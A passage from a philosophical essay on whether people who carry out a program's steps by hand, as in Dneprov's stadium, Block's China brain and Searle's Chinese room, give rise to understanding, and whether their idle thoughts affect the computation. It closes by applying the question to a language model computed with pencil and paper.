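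| How Vera works | Errors that survive | Runs of 10,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| each step once | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
| twice, independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |
| twice, repeating 32% of her errors | about 1 in 3,100 | 4% |
| twice, repeating 55% of her errors | about 1 in 1,800 | 0.4% |

The last two rows only illustrate the danger, because the patients were responding to a new digit each time, not repeating a step. But they suggest that Vera shouldn't make her second attempt straight after the first. She could come back to it later, or Karl could do it on a separate sheet. His quarrel with his brother may distract him as much as soup distracts her, but probably not at the same digits.

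### Disturbing a run and belonging to it

When a daydream makes Vera write the wrong letter, it has affected what is on the paper. A passing lorry could do the same by shaking her desk, and nobody would consider the lorry part of the calculation. Either way, the wrong letter breaks the rules, so it doesn't count against the claim that idle thoughts make no difference to a computation.

One way to tell whether a thought is part of a run or only disturbs it is to imagine the run without that thought. Without her thoughts about soup, Vera's work would go on as before, or better. If she is keeping the current state only in her head, that memory is part of the run, because she can't take the next step without it. By the same test, an intermediate abacus user's finger movements are part of her calculation, but her conversation with the experimenter isn't.

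Delay matters even less than error for Vera, because a pause between two marks doesn't change the run. In the students' digit task, by contrast, each digit stayed on the screen for a quarter of a second, so somebody whose attention lapsed could miss it altogether. Vera's digits are still on the paper after she daydreams. Laboratory error rates may therefore overstate how often someone who works at her own pace makes mistakes.

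A thought that affected Vera's letters in a regular way would be harder to dismiss as a disturbance. Suppose she wrote O whenever she thought of soup, whatever the digit, and otherwise followed the table. She would no longer be carrying out the parity checker's procedure, but on a causal account of computation she might be carrying out another one, with the thought of soup as one of its inputs.

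## A stadium or a nation of people who run one program

Vera could hand the second half of her row of digits to Karl, as long as she told him the last letter she had written. Two people would then be carrying out one computation, each doing part of it while thinking about something else. Philosophers and a Soviet science-fiction writer have imagined sharing a program among far more people, usually to argue that this could not produce a mind, and in 1956 a small group actually shared a program.

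### Simon's family proves theorems

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, designed a program called the Logic Theorist to prove theorems in symbolic logic. They first wrote it on index cards. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, their collaborator Shaw later got it to run on a computer.

*The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces the account in Simon's memoirs. One evening in January 1956, Simon gathered his wife, their three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card. Some cards held a subroutine, a small program that does one job within a larger program. Others held part of the program's memory, such as the axioms of logic. Each person waited until the routine one level up called on them, then followed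 the instructions on their card or read out its contents.

The group proved the theorems it was working on, but in Simon's account its members deserved no more credit for this than the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads to a result in geometry by asking him questions. The comparison slightly understates the boy's part, since Socrates wants him to see for himself why the answer is right, while a nine-year-old in the group could read out an axiom without having an opinion about whether it was true.

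Simon doesn't mention what anyone was thinking about. The argument about Vera's thoughts applies to each member of the group separately. If a person always sends the message that her card requires, the next person gets the same message whatever the sender was thinking. Her thoughts can affect the others' work only if they change her messages or distract somebody.

Simon's arrangement also fixed the order of the work, so if a child took a minute to notice his turn, everyone waited and the proof came out the same. When many people work at once, a delay can change the run even if nobody miscalculates. Suppose a student's rule is to pass on the first number she receives and keep the second. The number 10 should reach her before 11, but the neighbour who has the 10 is finishing a joke, so she passes on 11. Unlike Vera, who works alone, a group that works this way needs a clock or a rule that makes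 everyone wait for all the numbers they are due.

### Fourteen hundred students in a stadium

In Dneprov's (1961) short story *The Game*, Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" in Lenin Stadium. They sit in rows and pass binary numbers to one another according to simple rules. The narrator, for instance, passes on only the first four digits of each number he receives. After two hours the students are tired and chatting about other things, stopping only when a number arrives. A student from Saratov can't stand any more and leaves, so the narrator has to pass his numbers to the man who was sitting beside her.

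The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they were doing or speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He tells them that they were acting as a Soviet computer, the Ural, and running a translation program. The Georgians held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar and the Russians had the dictionary. They translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", and Zarubin concludes that somebody left early or broke the rules.

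The students' boredom caused no errors while it only made them chat. If the narrator is right to suspect the student from Saratov, her leaving out of boredom garbled a word. Her reason for leaving didn't matter. She had also complained of feeling dizzy, and if she had fainted, her neighbours would have faced the same gap.

Real students would probably have garbled much more. The narrator handles at least 70 numbers by the third hour. If everyone else handled as many, the students carried out about 98,000 steps. At one error per 1,000 steps, they would make about 98 errors. For an even chance of a perfect run, their error rate could be no higher than one in about 141,000 steps, or one mistake per student in about 2,000 such games. Some errors would disappear, such as a mistake in a digit that the narrator cuts off, but probably not enough for the sentence to come out right.

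Zarubin runs the game to settle whether machines can think. It shows that people can carry out the steps of a task without understanding the task, although one student protests afterward that this is impossible. Zarubin knows what the program is for, so the story doesn't show that a computation can exist when nobody understands it.

Zarubin then argues that if the students had no idea what they were doing, it makes no sense to talk about the thoughts of a machine built from radio tubes. A student called Golovin objects that single neurons have no thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. Zarubin replies that in that case the air in the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the participants could conceive. Golovin sits down, and Zarubin concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. He calls thinking "a higher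 form of motion of living matter".

Golovin gives up too easily. Zarubin makes Golovin's view sound silly without explaining why neurons can think together when students can't. An appeal to living matter doesn't explain the difference, because the students are alive too. The example is also weak support for Zarubin's view, because someone who believes that machines could think might readily agree that applying a dictionary and some grammar rules to one sentence isn't enough for understanding Portuguese.

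### Clerks in a robot and citizens with radios

Philosophers in the 1970s avoided that weakness by imagining a program as complex as functionalists could want. Lawrence Davis presented one such case in an unpublished talk at MIT in October 1974, which Dennett summarised in *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. Davis imagined that, for any functionalist theory of pain, a system that fits the theory could be built out of telephone lines and offices full of clerks, perhaps inside a giant robot. Whenever the system meets the theory's conditions for pain, the theory implies that the system is in pain, even though the clerks are calmly doing their jobs.

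Davis intended this as an objection to functionalism. Dennett, who is a functionalist, admitted that "there must be more to pain than that" seems the natural response. He similarly said that being an official in President Ford's administration might feel like something, but being the administration obviously doesn't. But he also sketched how parts without experiences of their own might make up something that has them, and he warned against trusting appearances, since a conscious person who lived ten thousand times more slowly than we do would hardly seem conscious to us.

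The clerks' calm makes it harder to believe that the robot is in pain, but it would be no easier if the clerks had toothaches, because that pain would be their own. If functionalism is right, the robot's pain depends on the pattern of work between the offices, and a toothache doesn't change that pattern unless it causes a clerk to make mistakes.

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block first imagines a body that looks human but has a team of little men in its hollow head. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show the input from the senses. One man's only task is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card says G and light 17 comes on. He carries out one line of a table like Vera's, but this table describes an entire human mind. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the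 current state, and the people together control the artificial body for an hour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better-known version of the case, which uses telephones. Each citizen has a list of numbers and calls them all when their own phone rings. The calls follow the same pattern as the signals between neurons in somebody's brain.

In Block's original version, only one line of the table applies at each step, so one citizen acts while everyone else waits. Many may do nothing for the whole hour, but they still matter because, for Block, a system's functional organisation depends partly on what it would have done with a different input or in a different state. A waiting citizen can think about lunch without affecting this organisation, provided he would still respond if his line came up. If he dozes off, he would not respond, so strictly speaking the nation no longer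 fits the table, even if his line never comes up.

The two versions also need very different numbers of people. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, discusses an objection by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who put the minimum for a table at a 1 followed by 30 million zeros. A table needs so many people because it has a line for every combination of state and input, and 100 million on-off signals can already form about that many patterns. A human brain has only about 86 billion neurons. Giving each one to a different person would take about ten times the world's population, though people can at least try to imagine a crowd that size. People's reactions to a billion citizens may be a poor guide to either system.

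*Four Challenges to Functionalism* acknowledges that real citizens would also "get bored and careless" but maintains that the case is intelligible. Block considers a related worry, that a flood on the Yangtze might upset the citizens and so disrupt the system even though the artificial body has sensed nothing. He replies that whoever describes a system decides what counts as its input, and he counts only the neural signals in the artificial body. Activity in a citizen's own nerves is no more an input than a piece of tape that a saboteur jams into a computer.

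The same would apply to a citizen's daydreams. Block concedes that the same people could be described as a system that takes their nerve signals as inputs, but that system would not be functionally equivalent to a human being.

Block concludes only that there is a "prima facie doubt" whether the nation has any mental states, and especially whether it has qualia, the felt qualities of experiences such as pain. If the nation can be in the state that functionalists identify with pain and feel nothing, that state is not pain.

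### Rules against minds within minds

One explanation for the doubt is that the citizens already have minds. On this view, a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as its working parts, so it matters that the citizens think, but not what they think about.

This explanation doesn't support any conclusion about electronic computers. If the stadium can't think because its parts are thinkers, that reason doesn't apply to a Ural, which is built from radio tubes. Zarubin needs the students to be a fair substitute for the tubes, and they aren't if a mind can't have other minds as parts.

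Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, included such a rule in an early statement of functionalism. He proposed that a creature can feel pain only if it has a certain kind of functional organisation and cannot be divided into parts that each have that kind of organisation. He added the second condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature in pain.

Block found the rule hard to word. If it excludes only systems whose parts are all sentient, it doesn't exclude the nation, because the artificial body is a part and isn't sentient. Excluding anything with a sentient part would imply that pregnant women can't feel pain. So he tried a version that forbids sentient parts only when they play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

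His counterexample to that version involves people much smaller than an electron. They live in a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible. For reasons of their own, they build spaceships the size of our elementary particles and fly them to imitate those particles. Together the ships behave exactly like carbon, oxygen and other elements. You settle there, eat plants grown from this matter and breathe it, and after a few years it makes up most of your body. Your synapses work as before. The crews play a crucial role, since your new matter gets its properties from them, but Block doesn't believe you would have lost the ability to feel pain.

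Block describes the little men in the hollow head as "sometimes bored, sometimes excited", and the crews could be too. He therefore rejects the idea that the head seems mindless merely because there is too much mental life inside it. He suggests that the difference lies in how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. The crews change nothing that a psychologist or neurologist could detect, whereas the little men replace a brain with something that works quite differently. Block grants that Putnam's rule could probably be reworded to separate the two cases, but he thinks this would only patch it.

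Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, measures how far a system's power to affect itself belongs to the system as a whole. This measure, called integrated information and written φ, is how much of that power would be lost if the system were cut at its weakest point. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from the claim that every experience is definite, having just the contents it has and no others. From this they infer an exclusion postulate, which requires the physical basis of an experience to be one definite set of units, the one with the highest φ. Sets that overlap it are not conscious. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes how the theory divides a whole universe of units into systems that do not overlap.

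The rule sometimes favours the larger system. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) proves that systems of arbitrarily high φ can satisfy the exclusion postulate, with the whole having a higher φ than any of its parts. In Block's nation, though, the neurons in each person's head are densely connected, while only sparse radio signals connect one person to another. The individual citizens would presumably have the higher φ, so they would be conscious and the nation would not, and it would hardly matter whether they were thinking about their radios or something else.

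In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2012) criticises both rules. He imagines visitors from another planet who look like woolly mammoths but trade, joke and write philosophy. Their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons. The visitors love Shakespeare, although none of the insects has heard of him. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist, who holds that consciousness depends on how matter is organised, has no good reason to deny that the visitors are conscious, even if the insects are conscious too. He also objects that Putnam never explained why a swarm of bees couldn't feel pain.

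He objects to Tononi's rule by imagining an election with a great many questions on the ballot, in which every voter receives the detailed results. With enough voters and questions, the electorate could become more integrated than each voter's brain, and under the rule all the voters would then lose consciousness. A single postal vote might be enough to cause this, though the voters would go on behaving and talking about their feelings as before.

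A real election probably couldn't connect people tightly enough. But the rule implies that people could lose consciousness without any change in their own brains, because they had become parts of something more integrated. Supporters of the theory can accept this, since they don't define consciousness by what it does. Functionalists can't accept it, so they can hardly use the rule to deal with the nation of China.

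Kammerer, in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a rule under which the parts' thoughts do matter. Under this rule, a whole lacks a conscious state if some part's role requires it to think consciously about the whole, and if the whole would lose the organisation that the state depends on without parts that think about it. Kammerer argues that the United States meets both conditions, because it couldn't act as it does if its citizens had no idea that they formed a country. The mammoths don't, because their insects know nothing about them and ordinary neurons could do the same work.

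The rule doesn't exclude Dneprov's stadium either, since the students had no idea what they were part of. The citizens in Block's nation may know that they are imitating a mind, but their knowledge isn't necessary, because a switch could do each of their jobs. Kammerer's distinction is similar to the one between idle thoughts and task thoughts. A citizen's thoughts about the whole count against the nation's having a mind only if the nation depends on them to work.

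Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Reply to Kammerer*, objects that the rule still allows some real or nearly real groups of people to be conscious, which was his main point. He says this is less a fault in the rule than in Kammerer's use of it against him. But the rule is then not much use to someone who wants to deny that people running a program could form a mind.

### What the members' ignorance shows

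Without such a rule, Zarubin can argue only that nothing in the stadium understood the Portuguese sentence because none of the students did. This kind of inference is unreliable, since no student weighs a tonne but 1,400 of them together weigh about 90 tonnes. It does work for some other properties, such as location. If no student is outside Moscow, the group isn't either. Understanding seems to be more like weight, since a person can understand English although none of her neurons does.

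Zarubin could reply that neurons are a bad comparison. They have no minds, so they can't report on what is going on around them, whereas the students could be expected to notice any understanding their work produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, devised by the philosopher David Cole in 1984, that addresses this reply. Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious. It is aware of neurotransmitters washing over it, of firing and of squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbours. If somebody told the neurons that all this squirting produced a person who understood English, they would find this hard to believe, but it would be true. Even if they thought only in Chinese, they could form a man who knew English and no Chinese.

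A component can therefore be intelligent and attentive and still be unable to judge what the whole understands. Cole's case is less persuasive to someone who accepts a strict rule against minds within minds, because that person will doubt that Cole would still be conscious. The case also starts from a brain that we already know produces understanding, so it shows that a whole can understand what its members don't, but gives no evidence that the stadium understood anything.

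The members' ignorance proves nothing about whether the whole understands, so inferring that it does would be as hasty as Zarubin's own conclusion. The systems reply to Searle, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese, therefore needs other support. Block points out that we know brains can produce experiences because we have both, and we know nothing comparable about nations. The artificial body's winces aren't evidence that the system feels pain, because its designers built it to wince as we do, but a functionalist would rely on the system's organisation instead.

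Block also admits that intuition becomes unreliable when the system is more like a brain. If each of the little men imitated one neuron, the system would work as we do psychologically, and he found it much harder to say whether it would have experiences. Yet these little men might be just as bored as those who each carry out one line of a table.

Understanding among the members wouldn't guarantee understanding in the whole either. If Zarubin had filled the stadium with 1,400 Portuguese translators, they would still have received only strings of 0s and 1s, applied the same rules and passed on the same numbers. None of them would have seen the sentence, so their knowledge of Portuguese would have made no difference to the translation.

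## The man in Searle's Chinese room

Each student in Dneprov's stadium handled only a small share of the numbers, so unsurprisingly none of them knew what the crowd was doing. Searle has one man carry out every step of the program. If running it produced an understanding of Chinese, he would seem to be the person best placed to notice, and Searle's argument depends on whether he is.

### From one man to every program

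Searle was attacking what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear this will say he didn't eat the hamburger, although nobody told them so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained general information about restaurants.

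Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching symbols in one batch with symbols in another. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he sends back answers. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. The people outside find his answers equally good in both languages.

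The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A man who knows no Chinese follows a program's rules for handling Chinese symbols, which he recognises only by their shapes.
2. His answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. He is aware of understanding none of the Chinese, so he doesn't understand it.
4. Nothing else in the room understands it either.
5. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese.
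6. The details of the program made no difference, so no program is enough for understanding.

The third step takes the man's own awareness as evidence. It is very good evidence about the man, although a few critics think he might understand Chinese without realising it. Searle also uses it as evidence about the program, which is harder to justify. He argues that in the Chinese case "the computer is me", and that any other computer has nothing more than he has. This argument works only if nothing else in the room understands Chinese, a claim Searle defends separately in his replies to critics.

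Searle later put the argument in a more abstract form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 premises: programs consist of formal rules, minds have meaningful contents, and formal rules alone are not enough for meaning. It follows that programs alone are not enough for minds. The argument depends most on the third premise, and philosophers usually take the room to be Searle's support for it. The abstract version therefore still relies on what we can learn from the man's awareness.

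Neither version implies that machines can't think. Searle considered the brain a machine that thinks, and he allowed that people might build another one. He denied only that a machine could think just by running a program.

### Harnad's periscope

Normally nobody can look into another being's mind to check whether it understands something. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001), the psychologist Stevan Harnad argues that the theory Searle was attacking creates an exception. Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's article, defends its central argument but thinks Searle concluded too much from it.

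Suppose that understanding Chinese is just being in the right computational state, and that this state can occur in any material. Then everything that runs the right program must understand Chinese. A person can't become a computer to find out what being one is like, but he can run its program. That puts him in the same computational state, so he can see for himself whether he understands Chinese. If he doesn't, running the program isn't enough for understanding. Harnad calls this method "Searle's Periscope".

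A critic of Searle might say that the man is too slow or is the wrong kind of hardware. Harnad answers that such a critic has admitted that something besides the program matters, which Searle's opponents were supposed to deny.

In a debate published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes argued that the man is the wrong kind of thing to run a program. He considered a man who works through the rules while telling himself how tedious they are and wondering what it is all for, and denied that this man is running the program. A computer's instructions cause its circuits to change, whereas the man reads his instructions, understands them and chooses to obey, when he could take a nap instead. For Hayes, the man only simulates a computer, as a programmer does when she works through her code on paper to find a mistake. On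 this view, the man's failure to understand Chinese is irrelevant, because the program isn't running.

If Hayes is right, an operator's mind matters a great deal, because he has to read the rules and decide to follow them, whether he is bored or loves the work. Neither Vera, checking her row of digits, nor Turing's clerk would then be running a program.

The other three participants in the debate disagreed with Hayes. Block thought that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that the rules cause to act. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, remarked that computers also put programs aside to work on something else. Harnad said that an implementation only has to go through the right states according to the right rules, whether or not it is thinking at the time. He later ridiculed, in *Harnad responds*, the idea that a mechanism could produce a ghost in the machine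 only if there wasn't one there already.

Hayes's worry was reasonable. He wanted to explain how a physical machine could have a mind, and an explanation that relies on a man who already reads, understands and chooses leaves most of that unexplained. But such a man might still be able to run a program, even if he doesn't help explain minds. Vera's letters depend on the digits and her last state exactly as her table requires, partly because she decided to follow it. Hayes admitted that his own idea of an implementation was "not exact yet".

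A better objection to using the periscope in the room is that when the man looks into his own mind, he examines only one part of the system that runs the program. He does all the moving and writing, but the system also includes the rules, the slips of paper and the stores of symbols. If the right program is enough for understanding, then the whole system should understand. Harnad concedes that Searle's papers left room for this objection, and he regards the version in which the man memorises everything as the decisive one.

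### Who else might understand Chinese

The systems reply accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does. The philosopher Georges Rey, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the man to a computer's central processor, which carries out the instructions. Nobody expects a processor to have every ability of the computer that contains it.

Searle found this reply so implausible that he was embarrassed to answer it. He couldn't see how a man who doesn't understand Chinese could come to understand it in combination with "some bits of paper". That phrase makes the papers sound trivial, but they would have to contain all the information the program needs about restaurants, grammar and the rest of Chinese life. The man only has to recognise shapes and follow instructions.

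Searle also argued that the reply implies that the stomach understands, because on some description the stomach processes information and runs a program. But a functionalist thinks only the right program is enough for understanding, and a stomach can't answer questions about hamburgers. Searle replied that people could interpret a stomach's inputs and outputs in any way they liked. This is the same problem as the rock in the morning sun, and the stricter accounts of computation can solve it in the same way.

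According to the virtual mind reply, running the program may create a mind that understands Chinese and is neither the man nor the whole room. Defenders often compare this mind to a character in a video game. A single console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither description fits the console. Marvin Minsky, and Aaron Sloman with Monica Croucher, suggested versions of this reply as soon as Searle's article came out.

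Perlis defended it in the debate with an example from chess. A person could follow rules about dots in an image and commands to a motor without ever discovering that there was a board, a piece or an opponent. If the rules were good enough, the chess would be brilliant, although the person would not be playing it in any interesting sense. Harnad answered that chess needs a player, and that here nobody would be playing. Both accepted that the person would not know about the game, but they disagreed about whether this meant that no chess was being played.

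### Breakfast, lunch and two slots

The questions in Searle's example are about a stranger's hamburger and have the same answers whoever gives them, so it is easy to overlook whose answers they are. Cole, who also devised the case of the conscious neurons, pointed out that a real conversation would include questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would have to answer those too.

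Suppose that Searle works in the room in the morning and Vera takes over at noon. The people outside ask the same questions, in Chinese, before and after the change:

| Question | Answer from the room | True of Searle | True of Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tall are you? | 1.62 metres | 1.80 metres | 1.70 metres |
| Where do you live? | Chengdu | Berkeley | Leeds |
| What did you have for breakfast? | rice porridge | toast | nothing |

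The answers don't change at noon, because they come from the program and its store of information. They also wouldn't have changed if Searle had eaten eggs or moved house. Cole concluded that the operator's beliefs, wishes and memories play no part in producing the answers. He made an exception for industriousness, since a lazy operator would stop working and produce no more answers.

Cole concludes only that if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that person isn't the operator. We should then expect Searle not to understand Chinese, just as we should expect him not to remember the porridge.

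Cole also argued that this person couldn't be the whole system. Suppose one program answers in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers describe one life and deny any knowledge of Korean, while the Korean answers describe another and deny any knowledge of Chinese. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so Cole concluded that there would be two minds, neither identical to the system. But a novelist can write letters from two characters who have never met, and nobody thinks this creates two extra minds. The contradiction shows that the answers don't describe the operator or the room, but they may not describe anyone else either.

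Hunger is a good test of Cole's point because the operator could easily be hungry while he works. Suppose he has missed lunch, and someone outside asks in Chinese whether he is hungry. Following the rules, he copies out symbols that mean "No, thank you, I've just eaten". Like Vera's thoughts about soup, his hunger makes no difference to the computation unless it makes him careless.

The person who wrote the rules could have made use of his hunger, however. One rule might require him to send back one string of symbols if his stomach feels empty and another if it doesn't. His hunger, *h*, would then be an input alongside the current state *s* and the question *x*:

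(new state, answer) = *f*(*s*, *x*, *h*)

Noticing that he is hungry has become a task thought, like reading a thermometer. The answer is now true of him and depends on how he feels, but he still doesn't know what the question was. If somebody brought him noodles, he wouldn't know that he had asked for them. So an operator's state of mind can affect the answers without giving him any understanding of them.

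If a rule simply required the man to answer truthfully, he would first have to know what the question meant, so somebody would have to translate it for him. He would then be talking through an interpreter, and the example would no longer be about handling symbols by their shapes.

zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, separates the two sources of answers by giving the room a slot for each language. An English question goes straight to the operator. If someone uses that slot to ask whether he knows what the conversation has been about, he might say he suspected it was some sort of Chinese language program. If someone asks the same thing in Chinese through the other slot, the reply that comes out means "Of course I know".

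These replies have different causes. The operator's brain produces the English reply without any help from the rules, while the Chinese reply depends on the rules, and the operator contributes little to it beyond recognising shapes. When Searle reports that he understands nothing, he is in effect answering through the English slot. A sensible operator, zinbiel suggests, would admit to having only a very limited view, like someone trying to review a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

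Searle's original room already took questions in both English and Chinese, and he used the contrast to show how much the English speaker has that the handler of Chinese symbols lacks. For zinbiel, the same contrast makes the English speaker a poor judge of the Chinese conversation. But the reply from the Chinese slot is no more reliable, because a program that understood nothing would also have to say "Of course I know" to pass for a Chinese speaker.

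### A mind the man can't detect

Harnad dismisses the second mind as an ad hoc invention. In his view, the theory implied that anyone who ran the program would understand Chinese, but when a man ran it and honestly reported that he didn't, the theory's defenders attributed the understanding to a mind he couldn't detect. Harnad says this kind of speculation could save even creationism.

Harnad takes more interest in the suggestion that the man understands Chinese unconsciously. People can sometimes dial a telephone number they can't recall. But Harnad thinks that unconscious mental states make sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that they should be brief. He thinks exchanging letters for a lifetime without knowing what any of them mean would be more like sleepwalking than understanding a language.

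This objection relies on his view that understanding must be conscious, which he considers the heart of Searle's argument. Someone who thinks that understanding a word mainly means being able to use it properly has no reason to accept this view. They might say that the room understands Chinese while doubting that anything in it is conscious.

Perlis rejected the charge that the second mind is ad hoc. The theory had always been that a mind arises from lower-level activity that needn't understand anything, as a person's mind arises from her neurons. Searle put himself at the lower level and found no understanding there, as the theory predicts. Perlis thought Searle had simply assumed there was no mind at the higher level. Harnad admitted that Searle's argument isn't a proof, but still thought its conclusion the only plausible one. He compared the room to a stone, since nobody can prove that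 a stone doesn't understand Chinese.

The comparison with a stone is unfair to the virtual mind reply, since a stone doesn't answer questions or run a program. But a drawback of Perlis's defence is that if the second mind never affects what the operator notices, nothing the operator notices can be evidence for it.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea of a second mind in 2002. He imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as finding it very implausible that carrying out the program should involve "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't impinge on the person's own consciousness.

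Any such understanding would depend on a great many people and their papers, as a person's understanding depends on her brain, so "disembodied" is the wrong word. The fact that the operators report no understanding is also weaker evidence against it in the larger room, for the same reason as in Dneprov's stadium. Penrose has other reasons for doubting that computation can produce consciousness, drawn from Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, and they don't depend on what anyone in the room notices.

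### What the man's ignorance leaves open

The inference from the man to the room has the same flaw as Zarubin's inference from the students to the stadium. In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Robert Damper gives Jack Copeland's example of a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan, although his organisation may have some. Damper objects that organisations can own things only because company law allows it, so they are not much like rooms. But Copeland needs only one case in which the inference fails, and he does not claim that the room understands.

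A small calculation shows how much the man's report should change anyone's mind. Suppose that before hearing it, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the program would make the man understand Chinese, a 30% chance that it would create understanding somewhere else, and a 60% chance that it would create none. The man then reports that he understands nothing. That eliminates the first possibility. The other two both predicted the report, so they keep their proportions and now have to add up to 100%:

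| Where the program creates understanding | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| in the man | 10% | 0% |
| somewhere else | 30% | 33% |
| nowhere | 60% | 67% |

The man's report lowers the total chance of any understanding from 40% to 33%. But it doesn't help to choose between understanding outside the man and no understanding at all, since the second is still twice as likely as the first. Someone who never expected the man to understand should not change her mind.

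Setting the man's ignorance aside doesn't help the functionalist either. Someone turning the handle of a mechanical adding machine may know no arithmetic, and his ignorance doesn't affect the totals, but nobody concludes that the machine understands arithmetic. As with the stadium, the functionalist needs a further argument, such as Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time.

Damper thinks the debate has lasted so long partly because Searle left too much for his readers to fill in. Nobody knows what it would be like to run such a program by hand. A reader who pictures a man with a phrase book will be sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese. One who pictures billions of steps that follow the workings of a Chinese speaker's brain may be less sure, even though the man knows no Chinese in either case.

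### A language model run by hand

A large language model is a more definite example of a program the man in the room could follow. It contains a long list of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while it writes. It uses them to calculate, from the text so far, how likely each word fragment is to come next. It then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, locates the intelligence in the rulebook rather than the man. Someone outside the room could ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. No finite book can list every sum, so the rulebook must contain a method that also works for sums its author never considered. Listing every reply is also impractical for ordinary conversation. By Choi's estimate, a table with one reply for every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words,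 would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Choi defines a system as knowing a subject if a description of fixed size lets it produce an unlimited number of independent outputs. A table that has to grow with every new answer has only memorised the subject. This distinction counts against picturing the rulebook as a giant phrase book. But Choi leaves consciousness out of the definition, so Searle could agree that the book contains an excellent method of addition and still deny that anything in the room knows what a number is.

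Nunes and Antunes (2024), in *Machines of Meaning*, imagine a rulebook that describes a complete simulation of a person who speaks both English and Chinese. They argue that if the simulation is causally equivalent to a real person, the man who works through it is only "an implementation detail". Searle would not grant the equivalence, because he thought a simulated brain lacks the causal powers of a real one. Nunes and Antunes are also wary of saying that present language models understand. They think fluent answers are not enough, because meaning depends on how a user of symbols is embedded in the world.

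The zinbiel essay says that language models understand much more than the programs of Searle's day did, but not very deeply, partly because they haven't learned by finding their way around the physical world. It also rejects using the Chinese room to settle the question. These writers disagree about what language models understand, but none of them thinks the man's ignorance decides it.

A person could in principle run a language model with pencil and paper. A fairly small model with 7 billion weights requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each fragment of text, or about 14 billion operations. At ten seconds per operation, a person working without a break would need about 4,400 years to produce one fragment and nearly 90,000 years to produce a reply of 20 fragments.

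At one error per 1,000 steps, he would also make about 14 million errors per fragment. Doing every step twice, as Vera did, might reduce them to about 14,000. Some would change only the last decimal place of a total and do no harm, but a misplaced decimal point could do a lot of harm. Searle was asking what would follow if someone did the work correctly, so these practical difficulties don't answer him, but they do mean that nobody can consult their own experience of having done it.

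For nearly all of that time, the operator would see only decimals, whereas Searle could at least look at the Chinese symbols and wonder about them. Speaking perfect Chinese would not help the operator during the multiplications, because he sees words only when he turns the question into numbers at the start and the final numbers back into a fragment at the end.

His mind could affect the answer at the moment of selection. Suppose that the text so far is the Chinese for "For breakfast I had", and the calculation leaves three possibilities:

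| Next word | Probability | Numbers on a 100-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| porridge | 50% | 1 to 50 |
| noodles | 30% | 51 to 80 |
| dumplings | 20% | 81 to 100 |

If the rules require the man to take the most likely word, he writes "porridge". If they require him to roll the die and he rolls a 73, he writes "noodles". His thoughts matter only if the rules let him pick whichever word he likes, because he is then operating one of Turing's choice machines.

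How the operator's private thoughts can affect the answers depends on whether he reads Chinese. If he doesn't, hunger can't lead him to choose dumplings, because he doesn't know which symbols mean dumplings, though he might choose the symbols with the fewest strokes because his hand is tired. A hungry operator who reads Chinese could choose dumplings because he wants them, and Cole's claim that the operator's wishes play no part in the answers would no longer hold. Every later word depends on the text so far, so the rest of the conversation might change too. But he could still choose only among the words that the calculation had left open, so he would have no way to say, for example, that he had eaten toast that morning.

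## The operator who has memorised the whole program

According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises all the rules and stores of symbols and does every calculation in his head, so that he can even work outdoors. The man still doesn't know which symbols mean "hamburger", and Searle argued that nothing else in the system could know it either, because the whole system is now inside the man.

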